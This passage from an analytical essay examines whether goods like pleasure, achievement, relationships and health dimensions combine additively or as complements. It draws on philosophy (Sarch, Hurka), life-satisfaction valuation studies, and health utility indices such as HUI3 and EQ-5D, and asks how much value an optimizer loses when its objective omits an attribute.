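Hurka also describes a more modest view, that a good life is well-rounded. The less someone has of one good compared with another, the more an extra unit of it is worth. A person with much more pleasure than knowledge gains more from a little knowledge than from a large increase in pleasure. The best life for most people will contain a mixture of goods, but Hurka accepts that an immense amount of pleasure could in theory make up for having no knowledge.

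In a CES utility function, this view corresponds to a finite elasticity of substitution (σ) above 1. A joyless life would be much worse than a balanced one, but not worthless. The view explains much of why one-sided lives seem bad without assuming that any good is essential.

### How pleasure and success might combine

Sarch (2009), in *On the Objectivity of Welfare*, tries to write down well-being as a function of pleasure and success in worthwhile projects. Most philosophers leave vague how the two combine.

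Sarch uses two imaginary people to argue against simply adding up the pleasure and success in a life. Jerry gets an enormous amount of pleasure from reading *Trash Magazine* and accomplishes nothing worthwhile. Kerry gets a quarter as much pleasure, but has an amount of success in worthwhile projects equal to that pleasure. If we add the amounts, Jerry's life is twice as good as Kerry's. Sarch finds this hard to believe, since Kerry's success might well make up for the missing pleasure.

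Because this example includes quantities, we can use it to estimate σ as well as to show that something is wrong with addition. If utility has the CES form with equal weights, σ is exactly 2 if the two lives are equally good, and lower if Kerry's life is better. In either case, assuming constant costs, an objective that omits worthwhile success would retain at most half of the achievable value.

But Sarch's judgment counts only against adding the raw amounts of pleasure and success, without diminishing returns. The example doesn't refute additive utility in the wider sense, because Jerry and Kerry are equally well off if well-being is the square root of pleasure plus the square root of success.

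One of Sarch's own proposals sets a minimum level of pleasure and a minimum level of success, and nobody who falls below either can have a minimally good life. More pleasure always helps a person with too little success, but their well-being only approaches a ceiling and never reaches it. Above both minimums, well-being is roughly the sum of pleasure and success.

The thresholds produce a jump in well-being that Sarch acknowledges is strange. Suppose both minimums are 10, so the ceiling for anyone who misses one of them is 20. Someone with 1,000 units of pleasure and 9.99 of success has a well-being below 20, and another 0.01 units of success raises it to 1,010.

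Sarch prefers another proposal, the Discount/Inflation theory, in which each good changes how much the other contributes. For people with no net unhappiness or failure, it has the form

well-being = h^f(a) + a^g(h)

where h is pleasure and a is success. The exponent f(a) is 1 when success is at its minimum level, lower when there is less success and higher when there is more. The exponent g(h) works in the same way. *Multi‐Component Theories of Well‐being and Their Structure* (2012), a later paper by Sarch, again finds this theory particularly promising.

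Sarch leaves the exact numbers open. The table below assumes minimums of 10, an exponent of 0.5 when the other good is absent, and an exponent of 1.1 when there are 50 units of it.

| Pleasure and success | Addition | Thresholds | Discount/Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 100 | 100 | 148 |
| 100 and 0 | 100 | below 20 | 10 |
| 22,000 and 0 | 22,000 | below 20 | 148 |

A life with no success has some value under all three theories. This matches Sarch's view that a pleasant life without achievements, or a successful life without pleasure, is still worth something. Under the thresholds theory, no amount of pleasure can make a life without success as good as the balanced one, but under Discount/Inflation 22,000 units of pleasure are enough.

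Discount/Inflation therefore doesn't fully answer the objection that led Sarch to reject addition. One complaint was that more and more low-quality pleasure could improve Jerry's life without limit. With an exponent of 0.5 this still happens, but much more slowly. Anyone certain that it should never happen has a reason to prefer a ceiling.

The size of the loss depends heavily on where the minimums lie and how fast the exponents change. Sarch says only that the minimums should be somewhat above zero, and leaves their exact position to be settled by further comparing the theory with people's intuitions about particular lives.

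### Saving additivity by describing the parts more finely

Defenders of additivity have a general reply to organic unities, which is that the parts have been described too coarsely. Zimmerman develops this reply with an example of malicious pleasure, in which John is pleased at Mary's pain. Zimmerman assumes that this pleasure makes the world worse, even if it benefits John.

Suppose John is pleased because he believes that Mary is in pain. The whole state is worth −10, while John's being pleased is worth +5 and no other part has any value. Mary's pain can't explain the difference, because John's belief may be false. Moore would say that the state has a value of −15 "as a whole", which combines with the +5 to give −10 "on the whole". Chisholm would say that the whole defeats the goodness of the pleasure.

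Zimmerman doubts that there is any goodness to defeat, because of what he calls evaluative inadequacy. "John is pleased" leaves out what John is pleased at. If that description is too incomplete to have a value, there is no +5 to add, and the −10 doesn't conflict with any sum.

In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz defends the broader view that the goodness of a thing is always the sum of the goodness of its features, while admitting that this is unpopular in both ethics and economics. Schwarz attaches value fundamentally to "ultimate bearers", such as being free from pain, so much depends on what counts as one. If enjoying real knowledge is a single bearer, its value doesn't have to equal the value of knowledge plus the value of enjoyment.

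I find this reply convincing as a defense of additivity, but it gives no reason to worry less about omissions. Using the earlier numbers, we can count "knowledge that someone enjoys" as one item worth 12 and "knowledge that nobody enjoys" as another worth 3. Addition then gives the right total for every life, but an objective that omits enjoyment still lowers the total from 12 to 3.

The finer items also can't vary independently, since knowledge that someone enjoys can't exist without enjoyment. Brown argues that additivity matters only where the parts can exist independently. The same is true for omission. An optimizer can raise the attributes in a proxy, such as knowledge and revenue, while others fall, and what matters is how those attributes combine.

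Another way to save additivity is to change the scale. Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum that ranks lives in the same order, so a value that looks like an organic unity on one scale is a plain sum on the other. The retained share doesn't change, so people can agree on how much is lost by an omission and still disagree about additivity.

### Judging amounts that nobody has experienced

These cases support some complementarity, because hardly anyone would trade pleasure for achievement, or variety for repetition, at the same rate no matter how little of one was left. The intuitions are much weaker evidence about whether losing one attribute removes half of the value or all of it.

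People can't easily set aside their own values when they imagine these cases. They are likely to feel bored when they picture an endless replay, though the mind in the example never is, and they tend to picture a universe without experience from a particular viewpoint. It is hard to know how much these effects distort their judgment, or even in which direction.

These lives are also unlike any that people have lived. Sarch imagines a person who can't feel pleasure or pain because of a genetic fluke, but achieves many remarkable goals. Hurka agrees with Sarch that this life is better than one spent joylessly watching paint dry. That comparison is fairly easy, and it counts against the view that achievement without joy has no value. To measure how much is lost without joy, we would instead have to compare the achiever's life with an ordinary happy one.

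Choices between gambles could in principle help show whether joy and achievement are worth more together than separately. Suppose parents must choose between two gambles for their child. The first gives an even chance of both joy and achievement or neither. The second gives an even chance of only joy or only achievement. If the parents care only about expected value, the gambles are equally good when the two values add up, and the first is better when having both adds a large bonus. Many parents would probably refuse the first gamble, but they might do so because its worst outcome is so bad. Their choice would also depend on guesses about lives they have never seen.

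When the elasticity of substitution, σ, is only slightly above 1, one good can make up for the complete absence of another, but it may take thousands of times the normal amount. A person who says that no amount of pleasure could replace all achievement may mean it literally, or may only be unable to imagine that much pleasure.

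## Life-satisfaction surveys and the income that would replace a loss

Life-satisfaction surveys cover losses that people have lived through, unlike the philosophers' examples. Respondents report how satisfied they are instead of putting a price on a loss, and economists work out that price from thousands of answers.

### How the calculation works

The researcher needs a survey that records people's satisfaction, their income, and whether they have a particular good, such as a living partner. The calculation goes as follows:

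1. Fit an equation that predicts satisfaction from income, the good, and other characteristics such as age and education.
2. Read off how many points of satisfaction go with having the good when everything else in the equation is equal.
3. Find the rise in income that adds the same number of points.

An extra £1,000 usually does less for a rich person than for a poor one, so many researchers use the logarithm of income. The equation is then

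S = a + β ln y + γz + other terms

where S is satisfaction, y is income, and z is 1 for people who have the good and 0 for people who don't. Losing the good lowers S by γ. Raising income from y to y′ increases S by β ln(y′/y), so the two changes cancel out when

y′/y = e^(γ/β)

The table shows the result for a loss of half a point.

| Income coefficient β | Income needed after the loss | Equivalent share of income |
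|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.2 times as much | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 times as much | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1.6 times as much | 0.61 |
| 1.96 | 1.3 times as much | 0.77 |

The last column is a version of the retained share. Someone who still had the good would need only that fraction of their income to be as satisfied as someone who had lost it but kept the full income.

The same preferences give very different sums in pounds depending on whether one asks how much money would make up for the loss or how much a person would give up to prevent it. At β = 0.2, a person with £30,000 a year would need another £335,000 a year to make up for the loss. To prevent it, the same person could give up £27,500 a year and be no worse off than if the loss had happened.

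### Marriage and bereavement

Blanchflower and Oswald (2004), in *Well-being over time in Britain and the USA*, used the US General Social Survey, whose interviewers asked about 1,500 Americans in most years from 1972 to 1998 whether they were very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. On the underlying scale of their happiness equation, an extra $1,000 of annual household income per person adds 0.0137, and being widowed instead of married subtracts 1.15. By this estimate, offsetting widowhood would take about $84,000 a year in extra household income per person (1.15 divided by 0.0137, in thousands), and offsetting separation would take about $93,000.

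Blanchflower and Oswald estimate that it would take about $100,000 of extra income to offset being widowed or separated, and about $60,000 to offset unemployment for a man. They advise caution, and note that these sums are large partly because extra income raises happiness so little. Happy people may also be more likely to stay married, which could bias the marriage estimates, although this is less of a concern for widowhood than for separation.

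Their equation uses income instead of its logarithm, so it treats money and marriage as perfect substitutes. It gives the same replacement income, $84,000, for a widow with $10,000 a year as for one with $200,000.

The General Social Survey interviews different people each time, so it can't show how the same person felt before and after a loss. The British Household Panel Survey repeatedly interviews the same group of more than 10,000 adults. In *Death, Happiness, and the Calculation of Compensatory Damages*, Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) found more than 2,000 bereavements that people in the survey had mentioned when asked what important things had happened in the past year. Powdthavee has also used life-satisfaction data to value contact with friends, relatives and neighbors.

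Their main measure rates mental distress from 0 to 12, and most people score 1 or 2. People who lost a partner went from just under 3 in the year before the death to 6.3 in the year of the death. Those who lost a child went from about 1.3 to 3.5.

Oswald and Powdthavee tried several kinds of regression to put a money value on distress. A *random-effects* regression allows each person to have a different usual level of distress. A *fixed-effects* regression uses only changes within each person's life. The last two rows below use a correction for income that the next part explains.

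| Regression | Partner, per year | Child, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, current income | £206,000 | £137,000 |
| Random effects, current income | £286,000 | £221,000 |
| Random effects, average income over time | £115,000 | £89,000 |
| Random effects, corrected income | £110,000 | £59,000 |
| Fixed effects, corrected income | £312,000 | £126,000 |

The estimated effect of losing a partner is similar in every row, at 2.8 to 3.1 points of distress. The rows differ almost entirely in the estimated effect of income. With fixed effects and uncorrected income, an extra £10,000 a year reduces distress by only 0.012 points, so it would take about £2.3 million a year to make up for losing a partner. The margin of error around 0.012 includes zero, and if the true effect is zero, no amount of money would make up for the loss.

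The satisfaction scores are more informative here than the sums of money. On a scale from 1 to 7, where the average is 5.2, people who had lost a partner in the past year scored about 0.9 lower, which is a large drop but still leaves them a little above the middle of the scale. If well-being were a product of several factors and a partner were one of them, their scores would probably be much closer to the bottom. However, only 89 people in this part of the data had lost a partner. Most of them presumably still had other people who loved them, whereas an optimizer that ignored relationships might remove all of a person's relationships.

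### What extra income does for satisfaction

The income coefficient β matters so much because it is in the exponent, and any estimate of it is open to doubt. Cheerful people may earn more because employers like them, which would make income seem to raise life satisfaction more than it does. Or they may care less about money and earn less, which would hide some of income's effect. Survey answers about income also contain errors, and random errors usually bias the estimate toward zero.

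One remedy is an *instrumental variable*, something related to income that has no other connection with satisfaction. Oswald and Powdthavee use two. The first is whether the interviewer saw the person's payslip, since recorded income should then be more accurate. The second is regional house prices a year earlier, since expensive housing tends to push up wages.

With these instruments, the coefficient on log income in the life-satisfaction equation rises from 0.091 to 0.698. By the formula above, making up for a loss of half a point would take about 240 times as much income with the first coefficient and twice as much with the second. Oswald and Powdthavee suggest that happy people work less hard for money, which makes money appear to have little effect in simple correlations.

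A statistical check supports the two instruments, but both are questionable. High house prices make owners richer and tenants poorer, which could affect satisfaction directly. The payslip variable includes a category for people to whom the question didn't apply. These people had much lower incomes and probably differed from employees in other ways that the equation doesn't account for.

People also compare their incomes with other people's. Blanchflower and Oswald find that, at a given income, Americans report less happiness in states where average income is higher, although the estimate is imprecise. Suppose satisfaction rises by 0.5 points for each unit of a person's own log income and falls by 0.3 points for each unit of everyone else's. If one person loses something worth 0.5 points, they need 2.7 times their original income to make up for it. If everyone suffers the same loss and all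 incomes rise together, satisfaction rises by only 0.2 points per unit of log income, so each person needs 12 times their original income.

The second number is usually the relevant one for the omission problem, because an optimizer that made everyone rich while neglecting friendship would not make anyone richer than their neighbors.

Lotteries avoid reverse causation because chance decides which players win. But a winner becomes richer than the neighbors, so a lottery study estimates something closer to the 0.5 than to the 0.2. A prize is also a single sum rather than a higher yearly income, and people who buy tickets may care more about money than people who don't.

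### An official price for a point of satisfaction

The British finance ministry's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* (HM Treasury, 2021) defines a *WELLBY* as one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. It recommends valuing a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. A program that raised satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years would therefore be worth £2,600 per participant in each year.

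The lower figure comes from the official value of a year in good health, about £70,000. The guidance puts people without health problems at 8 on the satisfaction scale and a state as bad as death at 1, so it divides the £70,000 by the seven points between them, which gives about £10,000 per point. The higher figure comes from dividing average earnings of £30,673 by 1.96, the coefficient on log income. This gives about £15,650, which is the price of a small gain in satisfaction scaled up to a full point.

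These values are still in use. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (February 2026), the government's manual for judging spending proposals, refers officials to the well-being guidance for the latest figure. In June 2026, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, answered a parliamentary question about plans to update that guidance but announced no new version (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

A flat price per point is simple and treats rich and poor alike, but it ignores the diminishing value of money. For large changes, HM Treasury therefore allows a calculation based on log income. The table compares the two methods, using average earnings and the coefficient of 1.96.

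| Fall in satisfaction for a year | At £13,000 a point | Extra income under the log formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | £6,500 | £8,900 |
| 1 point | £13,000 | £20,400 |
| 2 points | £26,000 | £54,400 |
| 7 points | £91,000 | £1,060,000 |

The last row shows a fall from good health to a state as bad as death. Read literally, the log formula implies that an extra million pounds a year would make up for it. Nobody has observed such a trade. The figure comes entirely from extending a curve that researchers fitted to data from people with ordinary incomes and much smaller losses.

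For moderate losses, the method can be compared with others. In an example in the guidance, sewage flooding inside a home costs about £145,000 per property at the flat price and £181,000 with the adjustment for large changes. When researchers asked customers what they would pay to reduce the risk, the result was about £102,000. The guidance points out that the satisfaction data come from people whose homes had flooded, while the customers were imagining it.

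### Why the answer is nearly always a finite sum

VoxEU's *A New Approach to Awarding Compensation in Courts*, a summary of the bereavement research for general readers, presents the method as a way to value "all sorts of things that we care for". The method applies so widely because its equation is based on the assumption that money can make up for almost anything.

Oswald and Powdthavee define the right compensation as the sum s that satisfies

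v(y + s) − D = v(y)

where v is the utility of income and D is the emotional cost of the death. D is a fixed number that doesn't depend on income. If v rises without limit, as it does when it is linear or logarithmic, then some s satisfies the equation however large D is. A regression of this form will produce a price for a child, and would do so even if no parent would accept any price.

They acknowledge that others disagree. They quote a law textbook that says "money can never really compensate" for a lost limb or lasting ill health, a statement they call confusing to an economist. They also cite the legal scholar Robert Cooter, who calls the death of a child an extreme case of an "incompensable" loss. In the terms used here, the textbook and Cooter treat health and children as essential goods. That view may be wrong, but these regressions can't show that it is.

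Whether an additive equation works this way depends on how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as income rises. With log income, a 1% rise in income lowers that value by about 1%. HM Treasury uses a figure of 1.3%, based on a review of international evidence, when it weighs gains to richer and poorer people. With any figure above 1%, the total benefit of extra income has a ceiling.

With a figure of 1.3, extra income can raise a person's satisfaction by at most β/0.3 points, where β is the income coefficient at their present income. If β is 0.2, that limit is 0.67 points. Making up for a loss of half a point would then take about 100 times their present income, compared with 12 times under the log formula, and no income would make up for a loss of 0.7 points. If β is 1.96, the limit is about 6.5 points, so no income would make up for the seven-point fall that was valued at a million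 pounds a year.

The Treasury's 1.3 is meant for a different purpose, and no survey includes enough people with a hundred times the average income to show which curve is right. But whether some losses are beyond compensation depends on the choice between 1 and 1.3. A figure of 1 also corresponds to the threshold for CES utility. If every good had a figure of 1.3, σ would be 1/1.3, or about 0.77, and every good would be essential.

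How the researcher enters the good itself matters just as much. Suppose satisfaction rises by 0.4 for each unit of the logarithm of the number of friends, and β is 0.5. Offsetting a drop from four friends to two then takes 1.7 times the original income, and offsetting a drop from four to none takes an infinite income, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Researchers often avoid this problem by adding one to the number before taking the logarithm. With the same coefficient, 3.6 times the original income is then enough to offset the loss of all four friends, so adding one makes friends a replaceable good instead of an essential one.

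### Whether money helps less after a loss

A better test would let the value of money depend on whether people have the other good. If money and that good are complements, extra income should raise life satisfaction less for someone who has lost the good. Suppose again that the loss lowers life satisfaction by half a point at the person's present income, and that β was 0.5 before the loss.

| β after the loss | Income needed to make up for it |
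|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 times as much |
| 0.25 | 7.4 times as much |
| 0.1 | 150 times as much |
| 0.05 | 22,000 times as much |
| 0 | no amount is enough |

An ordinary additive regression considers only the first row.

Oswald and Powdthavee ran a test of this kind by adding terms that let the effect of income on distress differ after each type of bereavement. They could not reject the hypothesis that all of these terms are zero. They also estimated the value of income separately for bereaved people and found it similar to everyone else's, so they don't think a lack of data explains this result.

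Their figures for the loss of a partner are less reassuring. In the random-effects version, an extra £10,000 a year lowers distress by about 0.1 points for people without a recent bereavement, and by about 0.4 points for those who have lost a partner. The margin of error on the second figure runs from a reduction of 1.1 points to an increase of 0.3. Money could help widowed people ten times as much as others, or not at all, so the test is too imprecise to rule out any row in the table.

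The estimates are uncertain, but five of the six suggest that money helps more after a bereavement. This would fit a study by Smith and colleagues, which Oswald and Powdthavee cite as finding that wealth softens the fall in happiness when people's health declines. Money can pay for care, a quieter home or time off work. But illness can also spoil much of what money buys, such as travel and restaurant meals, so it could raise or lower the value of money overall. The effect may well differ between someone who can't afford a carer and someone who already has several.

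Even a precise estimate of the interaction would not show whether a good is essential, because changing the scale can create or remove an interaction, just as taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. A good is essential if, however rich people become without it, their satisfaction levels off below what they could reach with it. To observe this directly, researchers would need to study very rich people who entirely lack the good.

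### Balance and necessary conditions

Psychologists can look for complements without using money. They might measure how well people's needs for autonomy, competence and close relationships are met, then test whether people with even scores are more satisfied than people with uneven scores and the same total.

A finding that balance helps would be evidence against perfect substitutes, but only weak evidence for complements. If satisfaction is the sum of the square roots of the scores on the three needs, someone who scores 4 on each gets 6.00, while someone who scores 6, 4 and 2 gets 5.86. Balance helps here because each need has diminishing returns, even though meeting one need doesn't make meeting another more valuable. To find complements, researchers would have to show that meeting one need does more good when the others are also met, which raises the problem of the scale again.

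*Necessary-condition analysis* tests whether high satisfaction ever occurs without a particular good. If close relationships are necessary for a very satisfying life, nobody who lacks them should report high satisfaction, though many people who have them may still be dissatisfied. On a scatter plot of relationships against satisfaction, the corner for high satisfaction and no close relationships would be empty. Ordinary regression fits a line through the middle of the data, and the average effect it estimates can hide this pattern, so necessary-condition analysis has an advantage here.

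But a corner can also be empty because few people could have been in it. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people includes ten who have no close relationships, and each of them has a 20% chance of being very satisfied. There is about an 11% chance that none of the ten is very satisfied, which would leave the corner empty even though close relationships aren't necessary for being very satisfied. A much larger survey would probably find some people in that corner, but it would be hard to tell those who are very satisfied without close relationships from those who ticked the wrong box.

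Something can also be necessary for high satisfaction without being an essential good. If nobody without close relationships ever scores above 7 out of 10, relationships are necessary for a score of 8, but a life that scores 7 could still be very much worth living. Similarly, in Sarch's theory of thresholds, a lack of achievement limits how high well-being can be but doesn't reduce it to nothing.

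### Adaptation to severe losses

People often recover from losses they expected to ruin their lives. Oswald and Powdthavee find that among people whose father died, average distress rose from 2.5 in the year before to 3.2 in the year of the death, then fell back to about 2.5 a year later. The death of a partner several years earlier had only a small estimated effect on life satisfaction, too imprecisely measured to distinguish from zero. Oddly, people who had lost a friend long ago were still less satisfied than others, while those who had lost a child long ago were slightly more satisfied. Oswald and Powdthavee don't explain these exceptions, and with so few cases they may be due to chance.

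The strongest view of adaptation, *set-point theory*, is that people always return to their own usual level of well-being. In Oswald and Powdthavee's simple version, a lasting loss lowers well-being at once, and the gap then shrinks by the same proportion each year. If the gap halves every year, a loss that begins at two points adds up to about 2.9 point-years over a lifetime, or about £37,500 at £13,000 per point-year. Without adaptation, the same loss would come to £780,000 over thirty years, before discounting. An assumption about adaptation can therefore change the total as much as the dispute over the income coefficient can.

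There is good evidence that people partly adapt to a loss, but it is doubtful that they adapt completely. Some readers took a well-known 1978 paper by Philip Brickman and colleagues to show that people recover fully from almost anything. Oswald and Powdthavee report that later work, including their own on disability, casts doubt on full recovery for severely disabled people.

The wording of the questions may also exaggerate recovery. The distress questionnaire asks how people have been feeling compared with usual. Someone who has been miserable for three years can truthfully answer "no more than usual" to a question about feeling unhappy, and will score as if they had recovered. The life-satisfaction question doesn't mention what is usual, but people may still come to judge their lives by a lower standard.

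Recovery in life satisfaction after a loss does not show that an omission would do little lasting harm, although people may get used to losing some attributes. A widow who is as satisfied as before may have found new friends, which would be substitution, or may have stopped expecting company. If an optimizer removed friendship from a whole society, people could recover only by ceasing to expect it. Children born afterwards would have nothing to recover from, and might report being quite satisfied with lives that people today would be horrified to lead.

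## Health valuations in which one dimension is at its worst

People who answer life-satisfaction surveys have rarely lost all of one attribute while keeping plenty of everything else. Health economists avoid this problem by describing such a life and asking people how good it would be. They might ask about someone whose only health problem is total deafness or constant severe pain.

### Gambles, years and thermometers

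In a *standard gamble*, people choose between living in a given health state for certain, such as blindness for life, and a gamble that gives full health with probability p and death otherwise. The interviewer varies p until the two options seem equally good. Someone who is indifferent at p = 0.7 gives blindness a utility of 0.7, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. Someone who hates risking death will give almost every state a high value.

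The *time trade-off* avoids gambles. People say how many years of healthy life would be as good as a longer life in a given health state. Someone who finds 35 healthy years as good as 70 years of blindness gives blindness a value of 0.5. This value is a retained share, with years of life as the resource.

Many studies also use a *feeling thermometer*, a scale from 0 to 100 on which people place cards describing health states. This is easier than a gamble, but researchers need a formula to convert the ratings into utilities.

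### From single dimensions to whole lives

No survey can ask about every combination of health problems, so researchers value a few states and calculate the rest. Most use *multi-attribute utility theory*, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1976 book. Its multiplicative form is

1 + KU = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ)

Here uᵢ runs from 0 when attribute i is at its worst to 1 when it is at its best, and U does the same for all the attributes together. The weight kᵢ is the value of U when attribute i is at its best and the others are at their worst. K is set so that U equals 1 when every attribute is at its best. With two attributes, K = (1 − k₁ − k₂)/(k₁k₂).

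| Value of either attribute alone | K | Value added by the other | The attributes are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.4 | 0.7 | complements |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | additive |
| 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.3 | substitutes |

Losing one of the two attributes leaves 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 of the full value. When K is 0, the formula becomes a plain sum.

Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) gives conditions under which utility must be either multiplicative or additive. The main one is that people's choices among gambles on some attributes don't depend on the fixed levels of the others. For example, a person who would accept a risky ear operation while able to see would also accept it if blind.

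"Complements" has a narrower meaning here than in the CES formula, because K depends on attitudes to gambles as well as on trade-offs. Suppose two attributes have an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2, and each is 1 at its best and 0 at its worst. Losing one reduces CES utility to a quarter, since no resources move to the other. If people raise CES utility to the power κ when they judge gambles, the remaining value is 0.25^κ, which is about 0.3 if κ is 0.87, 0.5 if κ is 0.5, and 0.7 if κ is 0.26. All three rows of the table are therefore consistent with σ = 2, and a positive K is not evidence that any good is essential. The value that remains when one attribute is at its worst is more informative, because under CES utility with a positive κ it is zero only if σ is 1 or less.

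### Four dimensions in Hamilton

Torrance, Boyle and Horwood (1982), in *Application of Multi-Attribute Utility Theory to Measure Social Preferences for Health States*, interviewed parents of schoolchildren in Hamilton, Ontario. They drew 148 names at random, completed 112 interviews, and could use the answers of 87 people. The other interviewees gave at least one answer that suggested confusion, such as rating a state below the one with every dimension at its worst.

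The parents imagined living in each state from birth to age 70 and valued it using the time trade-off method. The first four rows below are *corner states*, which have one dimension at its worst and the others at their best.

| What is at its worst | Mean value | Share who rated it worse than death |
|---|---|---|
| Physical function: needs help to get around and can't use arms and legs | 0.01 | 61% |
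| Role function: needs help with washing, dressing, eating or the toilet, and can't play, study or work | −0.01 | 59% |
| Social and emotional life: often anxious or depressed, with very few friends | 0.45 | 28% |
| Other health problem: blind, deaf or unable to speak | 0.39 | 26% |
| All four | −0.39 | 80% |

The four separate losses add up to 3.16, but the loss when all four dimensions are at their worst together is only 1.39. Once one dimension is at its worst, worsening another reduces the value by less, so the attributes count as complements in the formula. K is about 32 for the group as a whole. (Torrance and colleagues write the formula in terms of harm instead of benefit, which reverses the sign, so their own figure is −0.97.) Of the 87 parents, 79 individually treated the attributes as complements and 8 as substitutes. None fitted the additive form.

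Some of this apparent complementarity probably comes from how the health states were described. People who can't use their arms need help dressing, so the first two states partly describe the same loss. Torrance and colleagues also suspect that some parents imagined further problems that the cards didn't mention, which would make each single loss look too large.

The parents also valued two states with several milder problems, as a check on the formula. They gave these states 0.67 and 0.31, while the formula predicted 0.50 and 0.01. Torrance and colleagues could not tell whether the formula or the direct answers were at fault.

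Friendship is part of the social dimension, which has separate levels for having very few friends and for being anxious or depressed. On the thermometer, having few friends lowered the rating by 0.35 of the distance from the best level to the worst, anxiety or depression lowered it by 0.75, and the two together lowered it by 1. The separate losses add up to 1.10, which is more than the joint loss, so friends and peace of mind look like mild complements. To convert ratings into utilities, Torrance and colleagues raise each loss to the power 1.6, a figure from earlier research. The separate losses become 0.19 and 0.63, which add up to 0.82, while the joint loss is still 1, so the same answers make the two look like substitutes.

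A lifetime with very few friends but a happy and relaxed mood is worth about 0.90 by their formula. This suggests that having few friends does limited harm to people who stay happy anyway. However, the description still leaves the person some friends, and it assumes they stay happy when having so few might well make them unhappy.

### Eight dimensions in Canada and Japan

This work led to the Health Utilities Index. Its third version, the HUI3, covers vision, hearing, speech, walking, use of the hands, emotion, cognition and pain. Its designers chose dimensions that can vary independently, which avoids much of the overlap in the earlier study.

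The original Canadian scoring comes from *Multiattribute and single-attribute utility functions for the health utilities index mark 3* (2002), which used a random sample of people aged 16 and over in Hamilton. According to *Comparative evaluation of the health utilities index mark 3*, 504 adults provided the values, using both ratings and standard gambles. The formula, as SCIRE Project's *Health Utilities Index-Mark III (HUI-Mark III)* (2025) gives it, is

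U = 1.371 × (b₁ × b₂ × … × b₈) − 0.371

Each b is a multiplier that equals 1 when a dimension has no problem and is lower for worse levels. Death has a value of 0, and a state's value is negative, meaning worse than death, if the product of the multipliers is below about 0.27. The formula's values agreed well with direct valuations of 73 states from a separate survey, scoring 0.88 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

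Noto, Shiroiwa and colleagues (2020), in *Development of a multiplicative, multi-attribute utility function and eight single-attribute utility functions*, repeated the exercise in five Japanese cities. They fitted the formula to the answers of 774 people and tested it on those of another 263, with an agreement of 0.74. Their formula implies these values for a life with one dimension at its worst and the other seven at their best:

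| Dimension at its worst | Value of the life |
|---|---|
| Hearing | 0.54 |
| Pain | 0.47 |
| Speech | 0.46 |
| Use of the hands | 0.43 |
| Vision | 0.42 |
| Walking | 0.42 |
| Emotion | 0.39 |
| Cognition | 0.37 |

Losing one of eight equally important dimensions would leave 0.875 of the value if the dimensions simply added up, and 0 if each were essential. In the Japanese answers, losing any one dimension takes away roughly half of the value.

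K is about 500 in this study, so the formula is almost a pure product. Yet no single loss reduces the value to zero, because no multiplier falls below 0.37. Losing both hearing and speech leaves about a quarter of the value, and if seven dimensions are at their worst, having the eighth at its best adds only 0.1% to 0.2% of full value. Omitting one such dimension from a proxy would therefore do serious but partial damage, while including only one would achieve almost nothing.

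Most of these numbers are indirect, because Noto and colleagues converted thermometer ratings into utilities with curves they fitted to just three states. The value for emotion is also hard to interpret. The questionnaire describes the worst level of emotion as being so unhappy that life is not worthwhile, which should put it no higher than death, but the formula gives it 0.39. Respondents may have noticed the good health on the rest of the card and paid less attention to the statement about life not being worthwhile.

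### EQ-5D and the cost of a first severe problem

The *EQ-5D* is a shorter questionnaire on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Researchers in many countries have produced a *value set* for it, which lists a score for every combination of answers.

Paul Dolan published the best-known British value set in 1997, based on time trade-off interviews with about 3,000 adults. It has three levels for each dimension. When one dimension is at its worst and the others are at their best, the score ranges from 0.26 for extreme pain to 0.56 for being unable to do one's usual activities. The score is −0.59 when all five are at their worst.

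Dolan's formula subtracts 0.081 once for any departure from full health, and its interaction term subtracts another 0.269 once if one or more dimensions are at their worst level. Extreme pain alone therefore lowers the valuation by 0.74 and being confined to bed alone lowers it by 0.66, but the two together lower it by 1.05 instead of 1.40. As in the HUI3, the first severe problem lowers the valuation more than the next, which suggests that the dimensions are complements. The interaction term is crude, though, because it assumes the same overlap between every pair of dimensions.

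Many value sets for the newer five-level version add up a separate loss for each dimension, with no interaction term. They are easier to use, but they aren't evidence that health dimensions are additive, because additivity is built into the equation.

### States worse than death

The usual time trade-off can't give a value below zero, so Torrance and colleagues used a different question for states that people considered worse than death. People chose between dying shortly after birth and living t healthy years, then spending the rest of a 70-year life in the state. If the two seem equally good, the healthy years make up for the bad ones, and the state is worth t/(t − 70). Someone who would need 35 healthy years values the state at −1, and someone who would need 60 values it at −6.

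A few such answers could dominate an average, so Torrance and colleagues rescaled them to make −1 the lowest possible value. The averages in their table would be lower without this step, but the percentages would be the same. Eighty percent of the parents rated at least one state worse than death.

If value grows in proportion to time, a person who rates a state at 0.45 would find about 156 years in it as good as 70 healthy years. For a person who rates the state below zero, extra years only make things worse, so no length of life can make up for what is missing. Being able to move about and use one's limbs was essential in this sense to 61% of the Hamilton parents. This disagreement is not visible in the mean of 0.01, which combines many people who would rather not have lived with many who would value such a life.

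The worst possible HUI3 state scores −0.36 under the Canadian formula and −0.002 under the Japanese one, although the questionnaire and the method are nearly the same. In Japan, about 29% of the main sample rated this state no higher than death. Noto and colleagues think attitudes to states worse than death probably explain the gap, but they don't consider the matter settled. They also note that the Japanese value set for the five-level EQ-5D has a similar minimum, −0.035.

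### Spreading bad outcomes or combining them

A more direct test for complements asks people to choose between two gambles, as in the earlier example about a child's joy and achievement. In the first, a coin toss decides which of two attributes they lose. In the second, it decides whether they lose both or neither. People who prefer the first are *correlation averse*, and those who prefer the second are *correlation seeking*. As in the earlier example, complements should make people correlation seeking, and substitutes should make them correlation averse.

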